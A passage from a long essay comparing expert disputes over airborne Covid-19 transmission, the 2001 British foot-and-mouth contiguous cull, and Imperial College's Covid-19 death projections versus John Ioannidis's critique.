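The reproduction number measures how contagious a disease is, not how it travels. The lowest emission rate that Miller and colleagues cite is about 10 quanta an hour. At that rate, instead of 970, each singer at Skagit would have had a risk of about 2.6%, and the sick singer would have infected one or two people. An airborne virus can therefore have a low reproduction number and still cause occasional huge outbreaks if a few people emit far more than the rest. Later variants also weakened the comparison with measles. In August 2021 the CDC judged the Delta variant nearly as contagious as chickenpox, which doctors already accepted as airborne.

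The mask trials tested the effect of giving people masks or advice, and many people wear masks badly or take them off at home. In the Danish trial, fewer than half of the mask group reported wearing them as instructed. These results don't favor the droplet theory, because it also predicts that a surgical mask should help. A small trial can't rule out a useful benefit from respirators, but physics can't show how large that benefit is for a nurse who takes the respirator off for lunch.

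The aerosol scientists' sharpest complaint was that doctors demanded a standard of proof for airborne spread that droplet spread had never met. Miller and colleagues wrote that there was no direct evidence of infection by large, falling droplets for any disease. Nobody had run a trial to distinguish infection by these droplets from infection by aerosols at close range, and the usual evidence, that people near a patient fall ill, fits both. Droplet spread was the default assumption because Chapin's generation had made it so. The clinicians who resisted Meehl's formulas had similarly asked for a kind of proof they lacked for their own predictions.

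Hospitals had some reason to keep their default rules. They had used droplet precautions against influenza for decades, and changing the rules for every respiratory infection at once would have been a heavy burden. But the amount of proof required for a measure should depend on how burdensome it would be if it turned out to be unnecessary. Opening windows, moving events outdoors and warning people about crowded rooms imposed little burden, so modest evidence was enough to recommend them in spring 2020. Requiring respirators for all hospital staff needed better evidence, or at least a larger supply of respirators. Officials treated "airborne" as one decision that triggered every precaution, which delayed even the least burdensome ones.

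Committee membership probably contributed. Randall and colleagues point out that the WHO's infection-control committee had several experts on handwashing and none on airborne transmission.

### What was settled, and when

Inhaling the virus, both close to an infected person and across a room, is now known to be a major route of Covid-19 infection. How much each route contributes is still uncertain and probably varies from place to place, as in the two Berlin choirs. Many on the losing side changed their minds. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist, said on leaving the post in 2022 that the organization should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

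The WHO took 13 months to move from "NOT airborne" to accepting that aerosols were important, and more than 20 months to use the word "airborne" plainly. In March 2020 the evidence did not yet prove the aerosol scientists right. The WHO could fairly have said that the route was uncertain, but it was unfair to label the claim of airborne spread misinformation. Jimenez and colleagues think that earlier acceptance would have moved effort from disinfecting surfaces and installing plastic screens to ventilation, better masks and outdoor activity. Nobody can observe how many lives that would have saved, and estimates of Covid-19 deaths under different policies caused a separate dispute.

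Practice has changed less than the science. The 2024 WHO report accepts that people can inhale infectious particles at any distance, but it does not recommend full airborne precautions wherever such inhalation is possible. Its experts included Morawska, who had organized the 2020 appeal, and Klompas, and the WHO recorded that some held "diametrically opposed positions". They disagreed about what the new definitions would mean for hospitals, including the cost of respirators and fairness to poorer countries. Yuguo Li, the engineer who co-chaired the group, said agreement had not been easy to reach, according to CIDRAP's *Global health groups propose new terminology for pathogens*.

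In 2025 the US government disbanded the committee that had been rewriting the CDC's hospital rules, after a long argument over when staff need respirators. Scotland, by contrast, has revised its precautions to match the new terms, according to the Healthcare Infection Society.

In March 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that Britain's first infection-control guidance was flawed because it assumed the virus spread by contact. It recommended a body that includes experts on how viruses spread as well as clinicians, and that considers every plausible route of transmission. Campaigners for health workers said the findings had proved them right about transmission, but BOHS's *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn* shows that they expected little to change. The Greater Manchester Hazards Centre (2026) wants the government to put the precautions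 into law.

Hospitals now face the same question about other diseases. In *Respiratory Protection for VHFs*, which covers viral hemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, Stone (2026) notes that staff may have to choose their protection before the patient is diagnosed.

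## Foot-and-mouth disease in 2001: modelers and veterinarians

In March 2001, a few teams of mathematical modelers changed British policy on foot-and-mouth disease in about a week, whereas the aerosol scientists needed more than a year to change official advice on Covid-19. The government followed the modelers' advice and began killing healthy animals on farms next to infected ones, which some veterinarians were still calling a mistake 15 years later.

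Foot-and-mouth disease is a viral infection of cattle, sheep, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals that causes fever and painful blisters but seldom kills adults. Countries act drastically against it mainly because an outbreak shuts them out of export markets. Infected pigs breathe out the most virus, cattle catch it easily from the air, and sheep often show few signs. In the traditional response, called stamping out, officials ban livestock movements and quickly kill the animals on infected farms and on "dangerous contacts", farms that a veterinarian thinks the virus may have reached.

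### How the modelers came to advise

In early February 2001, pigs on a farm near Newcastle upon Tyne caught the virus, probably from illegally imported meat in their feed. Mansley's *The Challenge of FMD Control in the 2001 UK FMD Epidemic* traces the probable route from there. The wind carried the virus to sheep five kilometers away, a dealer bought ten of those sheep, and trade through two busy markets spread it around the country. When a slaughterhouse in Essex reported sick pigs on February 19, at least 57 farms already had the disease. The government banned livestock movements on February 23.

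The agriculture ministry's veterinarians ran the response, but there were too few of them. On March 11 the minister said he was "absolutely certain" that the disease was under control. The official Lessons to be Learned Inquiry judged in *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002) that it was out of control by any reasonable measure. On March 12 the ministry's own scientists tentatively forecast 1,000 to 2,000 cases in total, close to the final count of 2,026.

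On March 21 several modelers met and concluded that the epidemic was out of control. Roy Anderson of Imperial College London said on television that evening that it would not peak for many weeks. Two days later the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, announced a new rule requiring officials to kill all susceptible animals on an infected farm within 24 hours, and those on every contiguous farm (one sharing a boundary with it) within 48 hours. King's Science Group first met on March 26, after the announcement.

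Alex Donaldson, who ran the Pirbright laboratory that diagnosed the disease, sat on the group. In *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (Donaldson, 2016), he recalls that four teams of modelers dominated it and that he and Paul Kitching, its other foot-and-mouth expert from Pirbright, were often "spectators". Anderson's team had come to livestock disease by modeling mad cow disease in the 1990s, according to *The model crisis*. The team included Neil Ferguson, a physicist by training, whose projections of Covid-19 deaths caused a similar argument in 2020.

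The dispute was about the 48-hour rule for neighboring farms. Donaldson accepted the 24-hour rule for infected farms, because earlier outbreaks had shown that quick slaughter works. The whole group also wanted to vaccinate 200,000 cattle in Cumbria, the worst-hit county, but farmers' leaders and the food industry opposed it.

### The three models

The teams used three models of how the virus spread from farm to farm. The most important quantity was the average number of other farms that each infected farm infects, because the epidemic shrinks only when this is below one. The case for the contiguous cull had the following form, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose an infected farm infects 0.3 others a day for five days, or 1.5 in all. Slaughtering its animals a day sooner cuts this to 1.2, so the epidemic still grows. If officials also slaughter the animals on neighboring farms fast enough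 to catch 30% of the newly infected farms before they pass the virus on, the figure falls to 0.84 and the epidemic shrinks.

The Imperial model used equations for the average course of the epidemic. Donaldson objected that it ignored which species each farm kept, although species differ greatly in how much virus they give off and how easily they catch it. He also said it assumed a whole herd became infected at once and gave off virus at the maximum rate until slaughter.

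Researchers at Cambridge and Edinburgh, some of whom later worked at Warwick, simulated every livestock farm in Great Britain separately. Their model did distinguish between cattle and sheep. It gives the rate at which infected farm *i* infects healthy farm *j* as

rate = (susceptibility of *j*) × (infectiousness of *i*) × *K*(distance)

The kernel, *K*, falls as the distance between the farms grows. The team estimated it from cases in which investigators had traced the source of infection. A farm's chance of infection on a given day is 1 − e^(−rate), and the computer uses that probability to determine at random whether each farm becomes infected.

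A farm's susceptibility depends on its animals. A refined version, published by Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, uses this formula for Cumbria:

susceptibility = 5.7 × (cattle)^0.41 + (sheep)^0.20

A farm with 100 cattle scores about 38 and a farm with 500 sheep about 3.5. At the same distance from an infected farm, the cattle farm is therefore about 11 times as likely to catch the disease on any one day. (In 2001 the model assumed that risk rose in direct proportion to the number of animals, which exaggerated the danger to large farms.)

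Developers in New Zealand built the third model, InterSpread, to plan for an outbreak. It also simulated individual farms, but represented separate routes of spread, such as animal movements and wind.

The models supported culling neighboring farms because most new infections were by then local. The National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) reports that from the second week the disease spread mostly over distances under three kilometers. King defended the cull to a parliamentary committee by citing a figure of 17% for contiguous farms, apparently the share that became infected. In testimony quoted in *Wrong, but Useful*, he insisted that the models were based on this outbreak and not on a general idea of the disease. If 17% is right, about five of every six neighboring farms would have escaped infection anyway. The cull made sense only if catching the sixth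 early would save more farms than the five culled unnecessarily.

### The veterinarians' case

The veterinary epidemiologists Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor attacked the cull in *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (2006). They wrote that "unvalidated predictive models" had driven it, and accused the modelers of scientific opportunism. Nobody had checked the models against an earlier epidemic before the government acted on them.

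Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011), in *Destructive tension*, added that the models relied on data from dissimilar epidemics, inaccurate farm records and improbable biological assumptions. Their main argument was that, by their calculations, stamping out and the movement ban had brought the spread under control seven days before the contiguous cull began.

The calculation depends on the delay between infection and diagnosis. Mansley's earlier paper assumes a delay of five days, which it calls conservative, and subtracts it from the date when reported cases peaked.

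| Area | Reported cases peaked | Infections peaked | Contiguous cull began | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumfries and Galloway | March 22 | March 17 | March 26 | 9 days |
| Cumbria | March 27 | March 22 | March 26 | 4 days |

Sources date the start of the cull anywhere from March 26 to March 29, so the gap could be a few days longer. Another analysis, *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, fits the veterinarians' account because it finds that the epidemic's relative growth rate had been falling since the early weeks.

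The cull must have had little immediate effect on reported cases. It could lower them at once only by removing infected farms before anyone reported them, and later studies found the virus on only a few percent of the farms that officials culled as a precaution. The cull also removed healthy farms that the virus would otherwise have reached, but this could not have lowered the case counts for several days.

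The timing argument shows that growth had stopped before the cull, but not that the epidemic was already shrinking quickly. Nationally, reports stayed at 40 to 50 a day for about a week after March 27 and then fell faster than they had risen. With the same five-day allowance, infections began to fall around March 29, just as the cull was starting. The cull may therefore have sped up the decline even though it did not cause the peak.

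Mansley also compares north Cumbria, which had about 700 infected farms, with the rest of the country. Officials in north Cumbria did not carry out the contiguous cull, and half the farms there kept their animals, but the epidemic curve had the same shape as elsewhere. This is the best evidence against the cull, because it doesn't depend on a model. But officials there were also killing sheep on farms within three kilometers of an infected one, so the area still had preventive culling.

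The veterinarians thought the disease spread mainly through the movement of people and vehicles, not across the fences between neighboring farms. In Cumbria more than half the infections came from over 1.5 kilometers away, beyond the reach of a cull of immediate neighbors. Sporadic cases continued through the summer. New rules in late July required strict disinfection and licenses for farm traffic in the affected areas, and Mansley credits them with helping to end the epidemic.

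### The modelers' reply

Some of the Cambridge and Edinburgh modelers and their colleagues later simulated the epidemic with and without the contiguous cull (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, 2009). The table counts every farm whose animals were killed to control the disease, whether or not the farm was infected.

| Simulated policy | Farms losing animals (95% range) | Days |
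|---|---|---|
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 (9,499–16,188) | 346 |
| Cull the neighbors at lowest risk | 11,405 (9,105–13,186) | 234 |
| Cull neighbors at random | 10,413 (8,504–11,796) | 208 |
| Cull all neighbors | 9,223 (7,525–11,040) | 195 |
| *What actually happened* | *10,598* | *220* |

Tildesley and colleagues judged that the real policy fell between the random and lowest-risk versions, so on average the cull saved about 1,700 to 2,700 farms and shortened the epidemic by around four months. They think it worked mainly by reducing the number of farms the virus could reach, and to a lesser extent by removing hidden infection.

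They also conceded that officials had mostly cleared small sheep farms, although cattle farms were at greater risk, and that this poor targeting led to the loss of 1,000 to 2,000 extra farms and prolonged the epidemic by up to a month. The earlier models had not included this possibility. In the simulations, the cull reduced losses only where livestock farms were dense. For an outbreak starting in Devon, it cut the average loss from 1,029 farms to 469, but for one starting in Surrey, it raised the loss from 30 to 32.

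The modelers' strongest public claim cannot show what the contiguous cull added. The University of Warwick's *Foot and Mouth Disease* says that more than three times as many farms would have lost their animals if officials had culled only infected farms. But that simulation also leaves out the cull of dangerous contacts, which the veterinarians supported.

The 2008 paper tested whether the refined model could predict which farms would be infected or culled. Starting from conditions on February 23, the model gave the correct final status (infected, culled or untouched) for 92% of Britain's farms. About 95% of farms were untouched, so predicting that every farm would be untouched would have been more accurate. A more useful figure is that the model identified 12% of the farms that reported the disease, compared with about 1% for random guessing. Most of that skill came from predicting which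 parts of the country were at risk. Within Cumbria, the farms it picked had only about twice the odds of infection of the others.

Tildesley and colleagues argue that 12% is nearly as good as possible, because chance plays a large part in any epidemic. In their test, one run of the model identified only 13.5% of the farms infected in another run. This is a fair test of whether the model's errors look like chance, but a weaker test of whether the model is right, because runs of a model with more randomness built in would also predict each other badly. The test also used a version that the team had fitted to the whole epidemic, while the government in March 2001 had only rough early versions. The Warwick page itself describes the methods used to set the numbers in 2001 as "somewhat ad-hoc".

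### What the inquiries concluded, and how many animals died

The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry said that the preventive culls, though unpopular, had helped control the disease. But its chairman, Iain Anderson, wrote that it had not been his job to research the mass of veterinary and epidemiological data, so this was not an independent finding about the cull. The National Audit Office also reported that the new measures had helped, but it called for research into culling policy. A European Parliament committee wrote in a draft report that it was "controversial and doubtful" whether the contiguous cull had curbed the epidemic, according to The Independent's *Cull of 6.5m animals 'may not have affected' spread of foot-and-mouth*.

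The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, focused more on the next outbreak. Its 2002 report, quoted by Donaldson, said it was "not satisfactory" to rely on developing models during an outbreak. The report also recommended emergency vaccination alongside slaughter, partly because new tests could distinguish vaccinated animals from infected ones (Davies and Wright, *Farmers Weekly*, 2002).

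Estimates of the number of animals killed range from about four million to ten million, mostly because people count different things. The government's disease-control records list about 3.5 million sheep, 592,000 cattle and 143,000 pigs, or 4.2 million animals. Another 2.3 million died under a welfare scheme, because the movement ban had left healthy animals without food or space. The two add up to the usual figure of 6.5 million. The National Audit Office (2005) noted that this figure leaves out young animals that valuers counted with their mothers. Kitching and colleagues give about ten million for the epidemic and its control, and uncounted lambs and calves probably explain most of the difference.

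The contiguous cull caused only some of these deaths. Kahn (2009), in *Modeling disease spread*, wrote that the policy killed nearly six million animals, but that is roughly the total for the whole epidemic. Officials cleared roughly 10,800 farms, of which 3,619 were contiguous farms. The veterinarians' preferred measures also did harm, since the movement ban led to the welfare slaughter.

### Later outbreaks and policy

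Foot-and-mouth disease returned in 2007, when a vaccine strain escaped from the Pirbright site, which the laboratory shared with a vaccine manufacturer. Britain confined the outbreak to eight infected farms in Surrey and Berkshire without repeating the mass culls of 2001. *Predicting the Ability of Preclinical Diagnosis To Improve Control* suggests, based on this outbreak, that finding infected herds before they show symptoms may make preventive culling unnecessary. But the 2007 outbreak does not settle the argument about 2001, because officials caught the disease early, before markets could spread it, and the contiguous cull had been slightly harmful in Surrey even in the modelers' own simulations.

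British policy now starts with the measures that both sides accepted in 2001: quick slaughter on infected farms, movement bans and the tracing of contacts. Preventive culling and vaccination are available if these fail, and a 2002 law widened ministers' power to kill healthy animals to stop the disease from spreading. Modelers still study preventive culls. *Modeling target-density-based cull strategies to contain foot-and-mouth disease outbreaks* (2024) simulates different versions in four British counties.

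### Why the answer is still disputed

The response to the epidemic changed in several ways within about ten days. Army logistics officers reached Cumbria on March 21, and the three-kilometer sheep cull began a day or two later. On March 24 officials began killing animals on suspicion, without waiting for laboratory results. The contiguous cull followed within days. More veterinarians were also arriving, and the slaughter of infected herds was speeding up. Any of these changes could have helped bring cases down in April. Because they came so close together in a single epidemic, researchers cannot separate their effects using the case counts.

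The actual number of farms lost, 10,598, lies within the simulated range both with and without the contiguous cull, so even a perfect model could not have settled the dispute from the final total.

A comparison therefore needs an estimate of what would have happened without the cull, and the most detailed estimates come from the kind of model used to recommend it. Suppose that in one model the virus mostly crosses fences, while in another vehicles mostly carry it farther. Their developers adjust both until they reproduce the real total of about 10,600 farms, including those culled. Without the cull, the fence model might predict 13,000 farms, which would mean the cull saved farms, and the vehicle model 10,000, which would mean it wasted them. If the fence model is wrong, the error that led its developers to recommend the cull will also make the cull look like a success.

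King's critics and defenders often failed to address this problem. The modelers' early predictions agreed closely with later case numbers, but those predictions assumed that the new measures would be in force. The case numbers therefore tested the forecast with the cull, not the claim that the epidemic would have been much worse without it. Climate projections were easier to check, because scientists could measure actual greenhouse gas emissions and reassess old projections using those figures. Nobody can measure how many of the culled farms the virus would have reached if their animals had been left alive.

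The veterinarians' conclusion also depends on the claim that the epidemic would have died out about as quickly with traditional methods, and north Cumbria is the only direct evidence for this. Several of the veterinarians had worked for the organizations whose performance was in question, just as the modelers had worked on the models they later tested.

With better planning, King's group could have set up a real test by publishing forecasts for comparable districts with and without the cull, then starting the cull in some of them a week or two before the others. Ministers would have found it hard to justify such a delay while the disease seemed out of control. However, officials carried out the cull unevenly anyway, and the way they chose the farms makes the results hard to interpret.

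## Covid-19 deaths: modelers and their medical critics

Neil Ferguson, one of the modelers who advised on foot-and-mouth disease in 2001, led the Imperial College London team that advised the British government on Covid-19 in early 2020. The team projected about half a million British deaths if nothing was done to stop the virus. Its best-known critic was John Ioannidis, a Stanford physician known for showing how often medical research is wrong. Ioannidis thought the data were too poor to support drastic action and suspected that the virus killed a much smaller share of the people it infected.

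Neither man was simply an outsider or a domain expert. Ferguson entered epidemiology as an outsider, but by 2020 he had modeled epidemics for more than 20 years. Ioannidis is an expert in medicine and also a professor of statistics. They disagreed mostly about numbers, and researchers later measured one of the most important.

### Report 9

On March 16, 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues published *Report 9*, which gave projections for Great Britain and the United States. They adapted a simulation built for pandemic influenza, in which artificial people live in households, go to school or work, and meet others nearby. In the simulation, about a third of infections happen at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere.

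The inputs came from a few weeks of data, mostly Chinese. The team assumed that each patient would infect an average of 2.4 others when nobody was immune, based on the growth of the outbreak in Wuhan. They put the infection fatality rate, the share of all infected people who die, at 0.9%, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%. This rate is lower than the case fatality rate, which counts only confirmed cases. The number of infections doctors had missed was hard to estimate. Tests of people flown home from China helped, because the tests also picked up mild infections.

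An epidemic with a reproduction number of 2.4 starts to shrink once 1 − 1/2.4, or 58%, of people are immune. But those already infected go on infecting others for a while. If everyone mixes at random, the final share infected, *z*, satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−2.4*z*)

which gives 88%. The Imperial simulation gave 81%, probably because people in it keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues. That led to about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

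The 510,000 deaths were a projection for a scenario with neither government measures nor spontaneous changes in behavior, which Ferguson and colleagues called "unlikely". They also simulated two kinds of policy. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it, while suppression pushes the reproduction number below 1 and holds it there until a vaccine arrives. The suppression rows cover two years, and their ranges depend on the number of intensive care cases that triggers restrictions.

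| Simulated policy in Great Britain | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behavior | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: isolate the sick, quarantine their households, distance the over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine and distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 | About twice capacity |
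| The same, with schools and universities closed | 8,700–39,000 | Within capacity |

All these measures reduce contact between people, but none improves ventilation, which the aerosol scientists would soon ask for. Under suppression, distancing would be in force for roughly 70% to 90% of the two years. The team concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", but doubted that it could last and left its economic cost out of the analysis. Britain went into lockdown on March 23.

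### Ioannidis's objection

A day after Report 9 appeared, the health news site STAT published an essay by Ioannidis (2020), *A fiasco in the making*. He argued that governments did not know how many people had caught the virus, and that the widely quoted 3.4% death rate was meaningless because testing had missed most mild cases.

Nearly everyone had been tested in only one place, the *Diamond Princess*, a quarantined cruise ship where 7 of about 700 infected people, or 1%, had died. The passengers were mostly elderly, so Ioannidis adjusted for the age of the US population and estimated a death rate of 0.125%. With only seven deaths, the true rate could be five times lower or higher. Allowing also for later deaths and for differences in health between tourists and other people, he gave a range of 0.05% to 1%. The bottom of that range is below the death rate of seasonal flu, and Ioannidis wrote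 that if it were right, locking down the world might be "totally irrational".

Ioannidis then calculated that if 1% of Americans caught the virus and the fatality rate was 0.3%, a mid-range assumption, about 10,000 people would die. That would be too few to stand out among the usual deaths from flu-like illness. The essay also included a pessimistic case of 40 million deaths worldwide, which Ioannidis did not endorse. Ioannidis closed by warning that the long-term consequences of months of lockdown were "entirely unknown".

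The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied in STAT the next day that the crowded hospitals of Wuhan and northern Italy were reason enough to act. Waiting two weeks for a good survey would also mean about seven times as many infections if they doubled every five days, and 16 times as many if they doubled every three and a half days, which was closer to the truth in Britain that month. Ioannidis was right that nobody knew the fatality rate, but hospitals were likely to fill up at any rate near the middle of his range, so a government didn't need an exact figure to see the danger.

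### The disputed terms

The projected number of deaths is roughly

deaths = population × share infected × infection fatality rate

For Great Britain, multiplying the population of 65 million by the share infected (0.81) and the fatality rate among the infected (0.009) gives about 474,000 deaths. The full simulation, which handles each age group separately, gave 510,000. The disagreement is clearer for the United States, because both sides gave numbers for it.

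| US calculation | Population | Share infected | Fatality rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 9, no measures | 330 million | 81% | 0.8% (implied) | 2.2 million |
| Ioannidis's example | 330 million | 1% | 0.3% | 10,000 |
| Report 9's share, Ioannidis's middle rate | 330 million | 81% | 0.3% | 800,000 |
| Report 9's share, Ioannidis's lowest rate | 330 million | 81% | 0.05% | 134,000 |

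The death totals in the first two rows differ mainly because of the share of people infected, which differs by a factor of 81. The fatality rate, which was the subject of the public argument, differs less than threefold. Ioannidis used 1% infected as an illustration, not a forecast, but his low death total depended on it. Nobody was immune, so only a large change in behavior could have kept the share that low, and the essay questioned whether such a change was justified. The United States passed 10,000 recorded deaths in early April 2020 and eventually recorded more than a million.

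### What settled the fatality rate

People who recover usually have antibodies in their blood, so a survey of a random sample can estimate how many have been infected. One of the first such surveys, co-written by Ioannidis, covered Santa Clara County, California. In April 2020 the team found antibodies in 50 of 3,330 volunteers. The results seemed to support a low fatality rate, which the team estimated at 0.12% to 0.2%. Critics pointed out that people who suspected they had been ill were more likely to volunteer. The test had also wrongly flagged 2 of 401 samples from people known to be uninfected, which is consistent with a true error rate as high as 1.7%. At that rate, the test would have produced about 57 positives even if nobody in the sample had ever had the virus.

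This problem matters less where more people have been infected. A Spanish survey tested about 61,000 people from randomly chosen households, found antibodies in about 5%, and estimated a fatality rate of 0.8% outside nursing homes. The rate rose to 1.1% when calculated from excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected from earlier years. In England, a survey of about 100,000 adults found antibodies in 6% and put the rate at 0.9%, again outside nursing homes. An Imperial team ran the English survey, but the Spanish result did not depend on that team.

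Excess deaths also rule out very low fatality rates, even without antibody tests. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 24,000 excess deaths in New York City between March 11 and May 2, 2020, or 0.29% of the population. If the virus caused most of those deaths, its fatality rate in the city had to be near 0.3% even if every resident had been infected. Antibody surveys suggested that fewer than a quarter had been, which puts the rate above 1%.

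In *Assessing the Age Specificity of Infection Fatality Rates for COVID-19*, the economist Andrew Levin and colleagues (2020) combined antibody surveys and death counts from many places. They found that an infected person's risk of dying roughly doubles with every six years of age.

| Age group in Report 9 | Rate assumed in Report 9 | Levin and colleagues, middle of the age group |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.03% | 0.01% |
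| 50–59 | 0.60% | 0.4% |
| 60–69 | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 70–79 | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 80 and over | 9.3% | 15% (at 85) |

Report 9 assumed infection fatality rates that were somewhat too high for people under 70 and too low for the very old. Its overall rate was close for a country with as many old people as Britain.

Ioannidis later reviewed antibody surveys from 51 places and reported a median fatality rate of 0.23%. Part of the gap between this and Imperial's figure is real, because many countries have much younger populations than Britain. In 2022 an international team writing in *The Lancet* estimated that the global rate fell from about 0.47% in April 2020 to 0.31% by the start of 2021. Critics also objected to some of the surveys Ioannidis included, such as those of blood donors, who tend to be healthy. The dispute was settled in the first sense, in that the fatality rate in rich countries during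 the first wave became known and was close to Imperial's figure, but Ioannidis did not concede.

### Re-running the model

The fatality rate was only one input to the Imperial team's simulation. After the team released the code, programmers criticized its quality, and some doubted that it could reproduce the published results. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provided the files for rebuilding the tables and received a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent researcher runs the code. The certificate shows that the numbers came from the model, but it doesn't show whether the model was right.

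Four physicists at the University of Edinburgh, Ken Rice, Ben Wynne, Victoria Martin and Graeme Ackland, went further in the *BMJ* in October 2020. As outsiders checking the modelers' work, they re-ran the Imperial code and found that it would have forecast the first wave well if the Imperial team had used a reproduction number of about 3.5 instead of 2.4. Report 9 had therefore underestimated how fast the virus was spreading.

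The Edinburgh group also reported that closing schools could raise total deaths. Report 9's tables already contained this result. In them, the best mitigation policy cut deaths by about half, but adding school closures shrank that reduction to about 30%, which meant roughly 100,000 more deaths. Closing schools shrinks the first wave and leaves fewer people immune, so when the measures end, a second wave reaches old people who are no longer protected. This applies only if the measures end before a vaccine is available. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, so the finding is a poor argument against the school closures of that spring.

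The re-run resembles Hausfather's adjustment of old climate projections but is a weaker test, because the Edinburgh group had no separate measurement of the reproduction number and chose the value that best matched the deaths.

Neither exercise could test the projection of 510,000 deaths, because no country let the virus spread while its people went on behaving normally. Critics complained that such an influential figure could never be proved wrong. The complaint is fair, but the figure's two most important terms could be checked separately. Later evidence supported the fatality rate. The 81% infection rate is harder to defend as a description of what would have happened without government action, because frightened people stay at home without orders.

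Sweden shows how much assumptions about behavior can matter. In April 2020 researchers there adapted the Imperial approach and projected a median of 96,000 deaths by July under Sweden's relatively mild policy. The actual figure was about 5,500. Swedes had cut their contacts far more than the researchers assumed. Ferguson later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that very few models try to predict changes in behavior, "largely because we don't have a good quantitative and predictive understanding of them".

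### Forecasts that could be scored

In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter of the University of Cambridge asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public four questions about the pandemic's course to the end of the year, covering deaths, infections and the fatality rate. The experts included epidemiologists, statisticians, modelers and clinicians. For each question, people gave a range that they were 75% sure contained the answer. Well-calibrated people's ranges would have contained the answer about three times out of four.

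On average, 1.8 of each expert's four ranges contained the correct answer. About one in eight of the public's ranges did, and the most numerate members of the public were only slightly better. The typical expert expected about 30,000 British deaths by the end of December and the typical layperson about 25,000, while the official count was about 75,000. Both groups guessed too low in a month when critics were calling the modelers alarmist. The headline results pool clinicians with modelers, so they don't show which kind of expert did better.

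Forecasters compared models much more systematically through "hubs", which collected weekly predictions from many teams in one format. The US hub began in April 2020 under Nicholas Reich at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, working with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its organizers scored each team on the ranges it gave, penalizing wide ranges and, more heavily, ranges that missed the actual number. The naive forecast was that next week's deaths would equal this week's.

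Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022), writing in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, evaluated 27 models' forecasts of deaths and found that about two-thirds beat the naive forecast. A combined forecast, built from all the eligible teams' predictions, was the most consistently accurate. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times larger than errors one week ahead. Across 32 European countries, a combined forecast beat 91% of the individual models on deaths and 83% on cases. Combining forecasts helps because the models' errors differ and partly cancel.

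Deaths were easier to forecast than cases, since people who die in a given week were usually infected some time earlier. Forecasts of cases often failed when they were most needed, just before a wave started or turned.

Nikos Bosse and colleagues (2022) tested whether the models added anything to human judgment. Between October 2020 and March 2021 they asked researchers and volunteers to predict cases and deaths in Germany and Poland up to four weeks ahead, and compared the pooled predictions with the combined forecast of the hub's models. Two weeks ahead, the human forecast's error score was 11% lower than the models' for cases and 26% higher for deaths, perhaps because people could take account of news, such as an announced lockdown, while models were better at calculating later deaths from cases. Many of the participants were specialists, so the study did not compare laypeople with models.

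In 2020 Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner published a paper titled *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. That was true of some early models, with some forecasts too high and others too low. In April 2020 a widely quoted model from the University of Washington predicted about 60,000 US deaths by August, and the country reached that number before the end of April. The hub results show modest skill over a few weeks, but they can't be used to defend two-year projections like those in Report 9, because nobody scored forecasts that far ahead.

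### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry on modeling

In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, its November 2025 report on the government's decisions, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepted that modeling was an essential tool but criticized ministers for repeatedly mistaking scenarios for forecasts. In autumn 2020 the government's modeling group drafted worst-case scenarios for planning, and ministers used them in public to justify a second lockdown. When fewer people died than in the scenarios, newspapers and politicians attacked the modelers as if the scenarios had been predictions.

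Leon Danon, a member of the modeling group, testified to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that teams from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group, which made its advice less robust. Another member, Mark Woolhouse, said the advisers put too much weight on consensus and too little on minority views. The Inquiry judged that the consensus approach had worked on balance, but recommended that future minutes state how confident the group is and that ministers be trained in basic modeling concepts. John Edmunds recalled that modelers spent too little time on lockdowns in early March because they did not know whether such measures were politically acceptable.

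The Inquiry then made a mistake of the same kind. Its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, said in a statement on the *Module 2 Report* that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. The report's executive summary said that modeling had "established" this. The figure came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Imperial researchers. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that the wording overstated the certainty and that the Inquiry had misdescribed the counterfactual. Ferguson had confirmed that the model moved both the March 23 lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on March 16 a week earlier.

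In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that the word "established" was too definitive, but stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that the medical researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson called the 23,000 figure speculative modeling presented as historical fact.

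Some statisticians object more specifically that infections in England were probably already falling some days before the lockdown began, which they inferred from the dates of deaths. The veterinarians had made the same argument about the contiguous cull. If the statisticians are right, voluntary measures had already reversed the epidemic's growth, and the benefit of an earlier lockdown depends heavily on which other measures would also have come earlier.

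### Whether lockdowns were worth their cost

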